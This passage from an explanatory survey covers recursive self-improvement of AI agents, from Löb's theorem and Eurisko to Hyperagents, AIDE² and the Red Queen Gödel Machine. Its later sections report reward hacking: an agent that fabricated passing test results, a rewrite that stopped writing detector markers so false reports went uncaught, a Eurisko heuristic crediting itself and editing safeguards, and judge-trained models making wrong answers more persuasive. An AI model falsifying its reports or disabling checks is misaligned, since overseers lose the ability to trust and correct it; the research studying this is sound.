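An agent can, however, prove that a successor is safe if the successor uses weaker axioms than its own. Suppose an agent manages a company's backups and must never lose a file. Let $S_0$ be its basic axioms, and let $S_1$ be $S_0$ plus the statement "if $S_0$ proves an action safe, it is safe". Agent 1 uses $S_1$ and designs a faster agent 2 that uses $S_0$. Agent 1 can prove agent 2 safe because agent 2 deletes an old backup only if $S_0$ proves that no file will be lost, and the extra axiom in $S_1$ guarantees that such proofs are correct.

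Agent 2 designs a faster agent 3 that also uses $S_0$. It tries the same proof and fails, because the guarantee for $S_0$ was an axiom of $S_1$, not of $S_0$. It must reject agent 3 or give it axioms weaker than $S_0$. A designer who wanted 100 generations could start from $S_{100}$, with each system including a guarantee for the one below, but the same problem would return at $S_0$. Later agents could also prove fewer actions safe, so they might refuse useful work that slower, earlier agents would have done.

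The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner. To count that benefit, the machine must assume that the target theorems it will prove in future are true, which it can't prove in general. A faster problem solver is easier to justify because it earns reward directly.

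### Ways round the obstacle

One reply is to keep the successor from acting by itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. Agent 1 can then check each proof and act on the result without trusting the assistant. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The paper also describes two endless sequences of agents, constructed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. However, each agent still can't justify activating one exactly like itself.

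Limiting the length of proofs is not enough to escape Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for proof searches of limited length, and uses it to show that two copies of a program can cooperate even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. Replacing proof with belief doesn't automatically help either. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, because these logics contain the same rules that Löb's proof uses. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

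Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the wider problem in a technical report on Vingean reflection, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They treat the first agent's ability to reason reliably about its future versions as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion in line with human interests. To do this, the agent still needs a way of reasoning that Löb's theorem doesn't block.

Probabilistic reasoning is the most promising way around Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning. The paper asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no wish to modify itself. An agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once would have none, provided that the world rewards only its behaviour and not its code, because forcing itself to act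 differently can't beat choosing the better action in the first place. But such an agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made them all.

Their more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately, knowing only the rule by which its later self will decide. It depends on the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change only one response and that the agent can judge the value of its best future action as accurately as if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change itself. An agent with limited computing power may have a good reason, since new code could let it reach the same decisions faster.

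Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016, deals with limited computing power more directly. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes longer. The main requirement is that nobody can easily make money by betting against the probabilities. A reasoner can therefore hold sensible beliefs about its own future beliefs without a proof that they are correct.

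This approach doesn't yet provide a general result about trusting a successor. The system's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for Demski and colleagues' decision rule because it relies on what the agent would have wanted to commit to at the start. The system also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any moment, and a statement listing all of its current probabilities would be longer than any of those statements, so the agent can't directly consider its complete state of belief. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions would fix this, but they have not proved it.

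### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long, difficult proofs that a computer checks line by line. This greatly weakens the objection that proof search takes too long. A language model generates promising arguments directly instead of trying every short program, and its mistakes do little harm because the checker rejects invalid steps. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes self-modifying systems worth reconsidering, provided that every modification comes with a proof.

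Proof works best for properties of the code alone. Human experts had to confirm that AlphaEvolve's faster attention kernel was correct for every possible input, and a checked proof could replace their review. An agent could also prove that a new version of its scaffold never writes outside a certain folder. But nobody has axioms that would let it prove the new version will repair more bugs, since that depends on the base model and on future bug reports. Better provers don't supply those axioms. A proof checker also can't detect a false axiom about the world, because it only tests whether each step follows from the others.

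A better prover doesn't get around Löb's theorem, because the proof that an agent would need doesn't exist. But a system that checks a separate proof for each rewrite doesn't need to show that everything it proves is true. It can install a faster checker after proving that the new one accepts only what the old one would, since ordinary axioms can handle a statement about two programs. It can't prove from its present axioms that stronger ones are sound, so people would have to approve a move to stronger axioms, or the axioms would have to stay fixed. Within these limits, proofs can stop a rewrite from breaking specified properties, but testing is still the practical way to find out whether the rewrite helps.

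## Rewriting the part that does the improving

An improver is a program, so a system can rewrite and test it much as it does an agent. Testing an improver takes longer, though, because its quality shows only in the agents it goes on to produce, whereas a benchmark can measure within hours how well an agent repairs bugs.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat took up this problem at Stanford in 1976, after his first discovery program, AM, had stalled. AM started with 115 concepts about sets. It altered and combined them using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good then fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly for numbers. He designed his next program,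 Eurisko, to find new heuristics for itself.

Eurisko stores each concept as a record with named slots. One slot, Worth, holds a rating from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are records of the same kind, so one heuristic can rate, copy or alter another.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program Eurisko changed one of its own heuristics. One heuristic was to generalise any rule that had succeeded many times. Eurisko applied it to a rule called H12, changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The altered rule appeared relevant far more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and followed each only some of the time while it recorded the results. One that survived prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

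Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design heuristics. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 US championship. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to come back.

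The 1982 win is the better evidence of self-improvement. Lenat said that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko the year before. By 1982 it had general heuristics about the game, including one that favoured designs near, but not at, an extreme. This heuristic quickly led to an almost defenceless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet.

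However, Lenat did some of the improving himself. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. He reports no run without his deletions or without the new heuristics, so that split is only his estimate. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University had a similar complaint about AM, which he called "a methodological failure of AI" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and then failed.

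One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the discoverers of every highly rated conjecture. This was hard to prevent because heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually added a small core of code that they could not edit. He had also let Eurisko edit the loop that chose its next task, but those edits always caused bugs.

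In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that discovering heuristics was much harder than it first seemed, and stress the importance of how a program represents its ideas. AM defined each mathematical concept in a line or two of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics could fill more than a page of Lisp, and the same kind of edit nearly always ruined them. Lenat worked around this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko could also create new slots, inventing about one for every seven heuristics it found.

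This helped in some subjects but not all. Eurisko spent about 500 hours on elementary mathematics and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones about sets or numbers. People also had to enter many concepts by hand for each new subject. That limitation led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, according to the LessWrong entry on Eurisko edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, among others.

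### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models removed much of the need for Lenat's slots, because they can make sensible changes to a page of ordinary code. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used one in the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that improves other programs. It takes a program $s$ and a function $u$ that scores it, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

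The improver can also work on its own code, but first it needs a score for improvers. The natural choice is the average score of the programs that an improver $I$ produces on $n$ sample tasks:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i)\big)$$

Each round then applies the latest improver to itself:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t(\hat{u}, I_t)$$

The computation needed to score rewrites of the improver grows quickly, because each rewrite must be tried on every sample task. A round with ten rewrites and ten sample tasks requires a hundred separate improvement attempts.

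*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) classes the Self-Taught Optimizer as a partial case of a system redesigning itself, because only the improver's code can change and the base model's weights stay fixed. The method also needs a strong enough base model. On average, the improvers got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, probably because a damaged improver also carries out the next rewrite, so a weak model's mistakes build up.

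### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure chooses each change to an agent's code, but the agents can still get better at making the changes because they are tested on coding tasks. Getting better at most other tasks, such as writing poems, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first released in March, revised in November) describes a single editable Python program with two parts. A worker does the tasks, and an improver can edit both the worker and itself. At the start, the worker calls the base model once and returns the reply. The improver receives the program's code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, with an instruction to make any changes to the program.

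In the main experiments, the program can't alter the base model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing which archived version to build on. That rule is similar to the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The improver therefore decides what to change and how, but people still define what counts as an improvement.

The main runs trained each program on both jobs together for 100 rounds. In paper review, the worker reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the worker writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The training task was to make the robot walk forwards, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The scores below are from held-out tests, and the scores for the five search methods are medians of five runs.

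| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score of zero in paper review exaggerates the gain. The starting program scored zero because its replies were in the wrong format, not because the base model couldn't judge papers. Figures in one of the system's own notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers it was practising on. If the test papers had a similar mix, a program that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored about 0.50. Only the rise from there to 0.71 would then reflect better judgement. An existing reviewing agent built by people scored 0.630.

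The comparison with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is more informative, because that system had learned the format too. Hyperagents scored higher on both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Matching the hand-adapted system is still useful, because it saves people from having to adapt a system to each job. On the Polyglot coding exercises, Hyperagents did slightly worse than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which needs no adaptation for them. Their median scores on the full benchmark were 26.7 and 30.7 per cent, respectively.

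#### Moving the improver to a new job

One experiment tested whether the improver had learned anything general. Zhang and colleagues chose programs from the paper-review and robotics runs whose descendants had improved the most within a few generations. They gave these programs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. For 50 rounds the improver could change the worker but not itself, so any difference in results had to come from the starting worker and improver. The table shows the median gain over five runs, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

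| Worker | Improver | Gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The evolved improver accounts for nearly all of the gain. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, in a similar test, gained nothing.

The evolved improvers had built themselves tools that suit almost any job. One recorded every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were doing better than earlier ones. Another stored conclusions and plans. In one entry, the improver wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate, so it should try to combine them. A later entry recorded that the changes in version 65 had overcorrected, and that version 66 accepted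 94 per cent of papers.

The format problem affects this experiment too. The workers again started at 0.0 because the scorer couldn't read their replies, and much of the 0.620 may come from fixing the format. The original improver usually failed to fix it in 50 rounds, so the evolved one was better, but the size of the gain is weak evidence of how well it would improve a program that already worked.

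In two longer runs of 200 rounds, with the improver free to edit itself, programs that started from the evolved improver reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The evolved improver seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final score. It had also reached 0.630 after 50 rounds, so the extra rounds and the freedom to edit itself added almost nothing.

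In the other run, the system started from ProofAutoGrader, a grading program written by people, so there was no format to learn. After 200 rounds, its test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks from the search, it rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This run is probably a fairer guide to what the improver can add to a program that already works.

### AIDE²

Few people need a program that predicts conference decisions, but AI companies would pay a great deal for a better research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites such an agent. AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other.

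In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It edits the code, runs it, reads a visible score and tries again until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers its model calls and running its code. It then submits one solution. A hidden score, calculated on data the agent never sees, measures how good that solution is.

The outer loop treats the research agent's own code as the thing to improve. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one. A version's grade is its average hidden score over $T$ tasks:

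$$\text{grade} = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_T}{T}$$

where $h_1$ is the hidden score of the solution that the agent submits for the first task, and so on. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one to edit next. The tasks cover machine learning, hard combinatorial puzzles from programming contests, and the design of scaffolds for other agents.

The fixed budget prevents a version from winning simply by using more resources, as can happen in many scaffold experiments. The scores are hidden from the research agent, which discourages solutions that fit only the visible data. But the outer agent sees the grade of every earlier version and can gradually fit its rewrites to these particular tasks, so a fair test still requires other tasks.

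#### Eight days of rewriting

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The system accepted seven of them, the last at step 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The starting agent was a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco agent, so the run began well below the production agent's score.

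The number of acceptances is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If none of the 99 proposals were really better and all were graded, luck alone would produce about 4.2 acceptances on average, and roughly one run in ten would have seven or more. Luck probably explains fewer acceptances in practice, since some proposals crashed and many others were presumably worse than the version they edited. Two further complete runs accepted two and four proposals.

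Tests on four outside benchmarks are more convincing. ALE-Bench has programming-contest puzzles, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has problems from real research code. The WeatherBench 2 task was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike any task in the search. On all four benchmarks, the final version beat the starting agent and matched or beat the production agent. On a separate set of tasks, its reward-hacking rate was 32 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the starting agent.

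Srikanth and colleagues tested two discovered versions on the weather task. Both found the same kind of improvement in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the production agent each came close in at most one run. The result is striking, but it rests on a single task. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on both WeatherBench 2 and MLE-Bench, so the two rewrites the system accepted after step 47 raised the grade without helping on those benchmarks.

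#### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so it can spend its whole budget polishing one mediocre idea. The final version sorts solutions by five strategies, such as "conservative" and "ensemble", and usually picks the next one with a standard rule called UCB1. In its usual form, this rule chooses the strategy with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j}}$$

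where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average score of strategy $j$, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 40 tries, one strategy averages 0.70 over 25 of them and another averages 0.62 over 5. Their values are about 1.24 and 1.83, so the agent tries the second again, in case it has been unlucky. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution so far and develops it with a different strategy.

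The other major change is to the agent's prompts. The starting agent puts its full history into each prompt, so the prompts keep growing. The final version uses a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only when at least 15 per cent of its attempts have bugs. Its prompts were typically 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and around 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

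Not all of the new code is useful. One addition penalises suspiciously high scores, but it never changed which solution the agent submitted. Another repairs a scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever one crashed. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the agent's grade without making the agent a better researcher. The outside benchmarks don't use that script, so their scores don't have this problem.

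#### Trying a discovered agent as the improver

The production agent, a fixed program built by humans, did all of the rewriting in the main run. It produced a succession of better research agents but was not itself improved. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an "ignition test". They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent, which was also the version from step 47.

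The discovered agent's runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the production agent's with 0.782. The discovered agent got near its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, so the discovered agent might learn faster. But each agent had only three runs, and these varied widely, so neither difference means much. Giving the job to an agent that the system had written caused no obvious loss.

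One of the three kinds of task in the search was improving scaffolds for other agents, which is close to what the outer loop does. Even with that practice, the progress an agent made on research tasks over seven accepted rewrites may not make it better at the outer loop's job. The version from step 47 contains the first five of those rewrites, and the test can't show whether they helped with that job.

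### What would show a better improver

The ignition test is a swap test, which compares improvers directly. Let $I_0$ be the earlier improver and $I_1$ the later one. Each gets the same starting system $A$ and the same budget $B$, and a held-out benchmark $q$ scores the system it produces. The improver's gain is the average difference over repeated runs:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[q(I_1(A, B))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q(I_0(A, B))\big]$$

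Improvers need to be compared on the same starting system because improvement usually gets harder as a system gets better. Suppose an early improver raises a coding agent's score from 40 to 50 per cent, and a much later one raises it from 70 to 74. The later improver made a smaller gain, but it had only the difficult failures left to work on. Given the original agent and the same budget, it might have reached 55 per cent. Different starting systems can also make a later improver look better than it is, if an early change to the agent, such as a better log format, makes later faults easier for any improver to find.

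Many studies instead run the whole system twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested this way, and the version with the changeable improver scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But after the first few rounds, the two improvers were working on different agents, so a lucky early edit to one agent could have produced much of the gap, even if the later improvers were no better.

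The Hyperagents transfer experiment comes closer. The original and evolved improvers both started from the original worker, had 50 rounds each, and were evaluated on a held-out test. Apart from the format problem, the main weakness is that equal rounds don't guarantee equal computation, since an improver that reads its notes and score history before each edit may use more per round. AIDE²'s ignition test matched the starting agent and the number of steps, and fixed the budget for grading each version, but had too few runs to detect a small difference.

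In their October 2026 census, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 26 of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving also claim that their improver got better. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, which usually favours the new system. Only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting systems at a matched budget. The other claims may be true, but most of the evidence for them doesn't show whether the gains came from a better improver, a better starting system or a larger budget.

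Repeated runs are also uncommon. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies ran the full loop at least twice more and checked the results outside the search. In a random sample that a person also coded, the share among such studies was 14 per cent. Running the final agent several times measures how much that agent's score varies, but not how often the loop would find an agent that good.

Testing whether a new improver is better than the old one can take a lot of computing time. Suppose the final grades from a system like AIDE² typically vary by 0.01 between runs, and the new improver is truly better by 0.005. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 63 runs with each improver. AIDE² took eight days for 100 versions, so a 50-step run would take about four. Testing both improvers would take roughly 500 days of running time, although a company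 with enough computers could do many of the runs at once.

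## When the system games its test, or changes it

A loop that keeps every change that raises the score will keep changes that exploit a fault in the test as well as changes that make the agent better. Raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Testing the same version again exposes a lucky score but not a reward hack, because the exploit is part of the agent's code. It works every time and passes to every descendant.

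### How selection builds up errors

In this invented example, a benchmark has 100 bugs, and some of its tests are weak enough to pass if the agent merely suppresses the error message. Each version's score is the number of bugs it repairs plus the number it only appears to repair by exploiting weak tests.

| Round | Version | Truly repaired | Passed by exploit | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
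| 0 | Start | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| 1 | A | 45 | 0 | 45 | No |
| 1 | B | 42 | 5 | 47 | Yes |
| 2 | C, from B | 47 | 5 | 52 | No |
| 2 | D, from B | 44 | 11 | 55 | Yes |
| 3 | E, from D | 50 | 11 | 61 | Yes |
| 3 | F, from D | 46 | 13 | 59 | No |

The score rises by 21 points, of which 10 are real and 11 are false. Version E wins because of a legitimate edit, but it still has every exploit it inherited from D.

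The balance depends on how much the candidates differ in each respect. If their changes in true skill and in exploited error are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_b$, the expected share of the winner's gain that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

If rewrites have a spread of 3 points in skill and 2 in exploits, about 69 per cent of the gain is real. Once the obvious faults in the agent are fixed, the spread in skill may fall to only 1 point. If exploits are still as easy to find, only 20 per cent of the gain is then real. A long run can therefore shift from improving the agent to exploiting the test, even if the test and the rule for keeping versions stay the same.

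Held-out tasks reveal the problem only if the exploit fails on them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use a number $\lambda$ to measure how far the final grader shares the errors of the grader that guided the search. The final score overstates the real gain by $\lambda$ times the rise in exploited error. If the held-out bugs have equally weak tests, $\lambda$ is 1, and the final score includes all 11 false points.

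### An agent that disabled the detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of reward hacking. When prompts grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault in a separate run of 150 rounds, which scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

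To catch the false reports, the researchers had the scaffold write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding false reports. Once it made no false reports, it could earn up to one more for using a tool in every call to the model.

One agent reached an average of 1.67 without gaming the test. Its lineage had improved the logging and then added code that removed a reported tool call from the text if no tool had run. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after two rewrites. It had stopped writing the markers, so the detector found nothing, but the false reports remained. Its instructions had told it to leave the markers alone. The edit looks like tidying and has a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers, so it is unclear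 whether the model was trying to cheat. Selection would have favoured this agent over the first one in either case, because its score was higher.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code wasn't enough, because the agent still controlled the log that the detector read. Similarly, the Eurisko heuristic that got credit for other heuristics' discoveries could edit the records used to rate it. A separate process that recorded tool calls outside the agent's reach would have blocked this particular trick.

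### When the judge is a model

A programmer can find and fix the definite fault in a weak software test, but the ways a language model can be wrong as a judge are much harder to list. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. Each model acted as its own judge, without access to the correct answers, and the judge's approval was the reward.

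For a model with 4 billion parameters, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while the model's accuracy on 1,319 test problems went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent, averaged over three runs. After five rounds of training, the judge still approved about 90 per cent of answers, and accuracy had not clearly changed.

Training had made the wrong answers more persuasive. Zhou measured how often the judge, as it was before any training, approved wrong answers. The share it approved rose from 65 to 89 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44 to 93 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the number of wrong answers barely changed.

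A control run shows that the judge was the cause. It used the same data and training method but rewarded the model for matching the correct answer. The judge's scores didn't become inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The models were small and got four answers in five wrong, which left many errors to make more convincing, so a stronger model might do less damage. Adding judges doesn't seem to solve the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that judges from other model families also accepted many of the errors, as did a strict panel of three.

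### Passing every test and failing the task

A test can also measure a small step accurately and still be a poor guide to the whole job. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop that ran for 123 rounds. In each round, a robot attempted its tasks, the system judged every step and grouped the failures, and a coding agent looked at camera images of the failures and proposed a fix, which could be new code or a request for another model, such as one that plans movements.

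According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the loop accepted a change only after it passed replays of earlier failures, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot still never succeeded at the target task. One evaluator counted an object as reached once the robot came within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also repaired the surrounding system about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

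A faulty evaluator can cause an agent to misdiagnose failures as well as keep the wrong changes. Early in the run, the robot confidently picked out objects that resembled its target, and the agent tried to improve how these candidates were ranked. The researchers then corrected the evaluator so that it reported when no camera could see the target. With that information, the agent asked for a model that chooses where to look, found a bug in the planner it received, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot searched for objects that were out of view, and failures of this kind disappeared.

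In a census of 114 studies, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 24 in which gains on the score that guided the loop carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate check. Several of these involved chance or a change of subject rather than an exploit. In a system called R²Flow, however, most of the edits accepted on the basis of a learned reward raised that reward but lowered the verified score on held-out tasks. The number of such cases is unknown, because 64 of the 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving don't report the pairs of scores needed to detect one.

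### A run in which reward hacking fell

Selection doesn't always make reward hacking worse. AIDE² rewrites a research agent and grades it on hidden scores. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing faster GPU kernels, a kind of task the search had not used. The agents' only speed feedback came from timing each kernel by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained.

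They checked 38 combinations of kernel and training program. A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster by itself and then either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
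| Weco's human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall during the run is probably real, but the final version leads the human-built agent by only three combinations, which could easily be chance. The definition is also broad enough to include both kernels that exploit the timing test and legitimate ones that happen to work better on the test's input than in a real training run. The fall may therefore owe as much to more careful engineering as to less cheating.

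Hidden scoring is the most natural explanation, because the outer loop tended to discard agents whose solutions fitted only the visible score. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current best version on the visible score, so a loop that selected on that score would have ranked them above it.

But Srikanth and colleagues didn't run such a loop for comparison, and they can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is a simple reminder, which the final version adds to every prompt for code, that a private test will score the solution and that the model should prefer robust approaches. This reminder could reduce hacking on any task, including the kernels.

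The agent also must not be able to alter the hidden scoring. The final version's repair to a faulty scoring script was legitimate, but it shows that a rewrite could affect the hidden score. A less legitimate patch might have raised the agent's grade too.

### Why a fixed test also limits progress

Even when the agent cannot access the test, scores may get so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good versions from better ones. Exploits can also become the only way to raise the score, as when an agent has solved 55 of 60 tasks and the other 5 have faulty tests that reject every correct repair.

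*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer that accepts or rejects them. By the end of the search, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the best writer's test papers, although it agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78 per cent of the time. Because the reviewer accepted every paper, the search could not use its verdicts to choose a better writer.

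The system, first released in June 2026, lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

### One epoch of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each with an improver, agents that do tasks and agents that evaluate them. The improver can edit all of these, including itself. It can't edit the code that runs the search and calculates the scores. The search is divided into epochs, and in the paper-writing experiment an epoch goes as follows:

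1. Freeze. The system fixes one reviewer for the whole epoch.
2. Search. The improver writes new versions of the workspaces. The frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the papers that each writer produces, and the system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lineage method to decide which versions to extend.
3. Test the challengers. The new workspaces also contain new reviewers. The system scores these on an anchor, a fixed set of real papers with known human decisions.
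4. Compare. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the best pessimistic estimate of its accuracy on the anchor replaces the current reviewer. If no challenger is strictly better, the current reviewer stays.
5. Erase. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the rankings. It keeps results that didn't, and has the new reviewer judge old papers only when the search returns to them.

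The freezing and erasing are needed because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. When Iacob and colleagues turned off the erasing, rankings hardly changed after a replacement, and the old evidence eventually stopped further replacements. Each epoch is about twice as long as the last, so the total effort spent rejudging old work stays in proportion to the search budget.

In step 4, the system can also add an adversarial pool of the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. New reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The pool is meant to correct a bias towards AI-written papers, which a reviewer evolved by the baseline method accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. With the pool, the search chose a reviewer that accepted about 30 per cent of both. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the reviewer before the change.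 Some loss is to be expected, because the pool also rewards rejecting good AI-written papers.

### Results in coding, papers and proofs

The baseline is a similar search that keeps its evaluator fixed. The table compares the best agent from each method.

| Work | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Who or what judged the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | Software tests |
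| Polyglot, 166 coding exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% | Software tests |
| Paper writing, share accepted | 21.8% | 40.5% | Four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, mean score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three AI graders |

The coding results are the most trustworthy but the least impressive. The agents solved two more tasks on DeepSWE and three more on Polyglot, so chance could explain both gains. In these searches, software tests still scored the coding agents, and an evolving code reviewer provided a second assessment.

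The reviewer's second opinion was nearly worthless on DeepSWE when the search found its best coding agent. The system had replaced the reviewer three times by then, but every reviewer before the last accepted more than four-fifths of the patches that failed the software tests. If the reviewer helped at all, it may have been because the improver worked on both the coding agent and the reviewer in one workspace. In that search, 83 per cent of the accepted code changes either touched code that the two shared or changed both.

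In paper writing, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. Even without the system's own reviewer on the panel, the acceptance rate rises from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent. However, all four reviewers used GPT-5.5, which also powered the writers. If the reviewers all overrate a certain style, the writers could have learned to exploit that, as the models did in Zhou's study.

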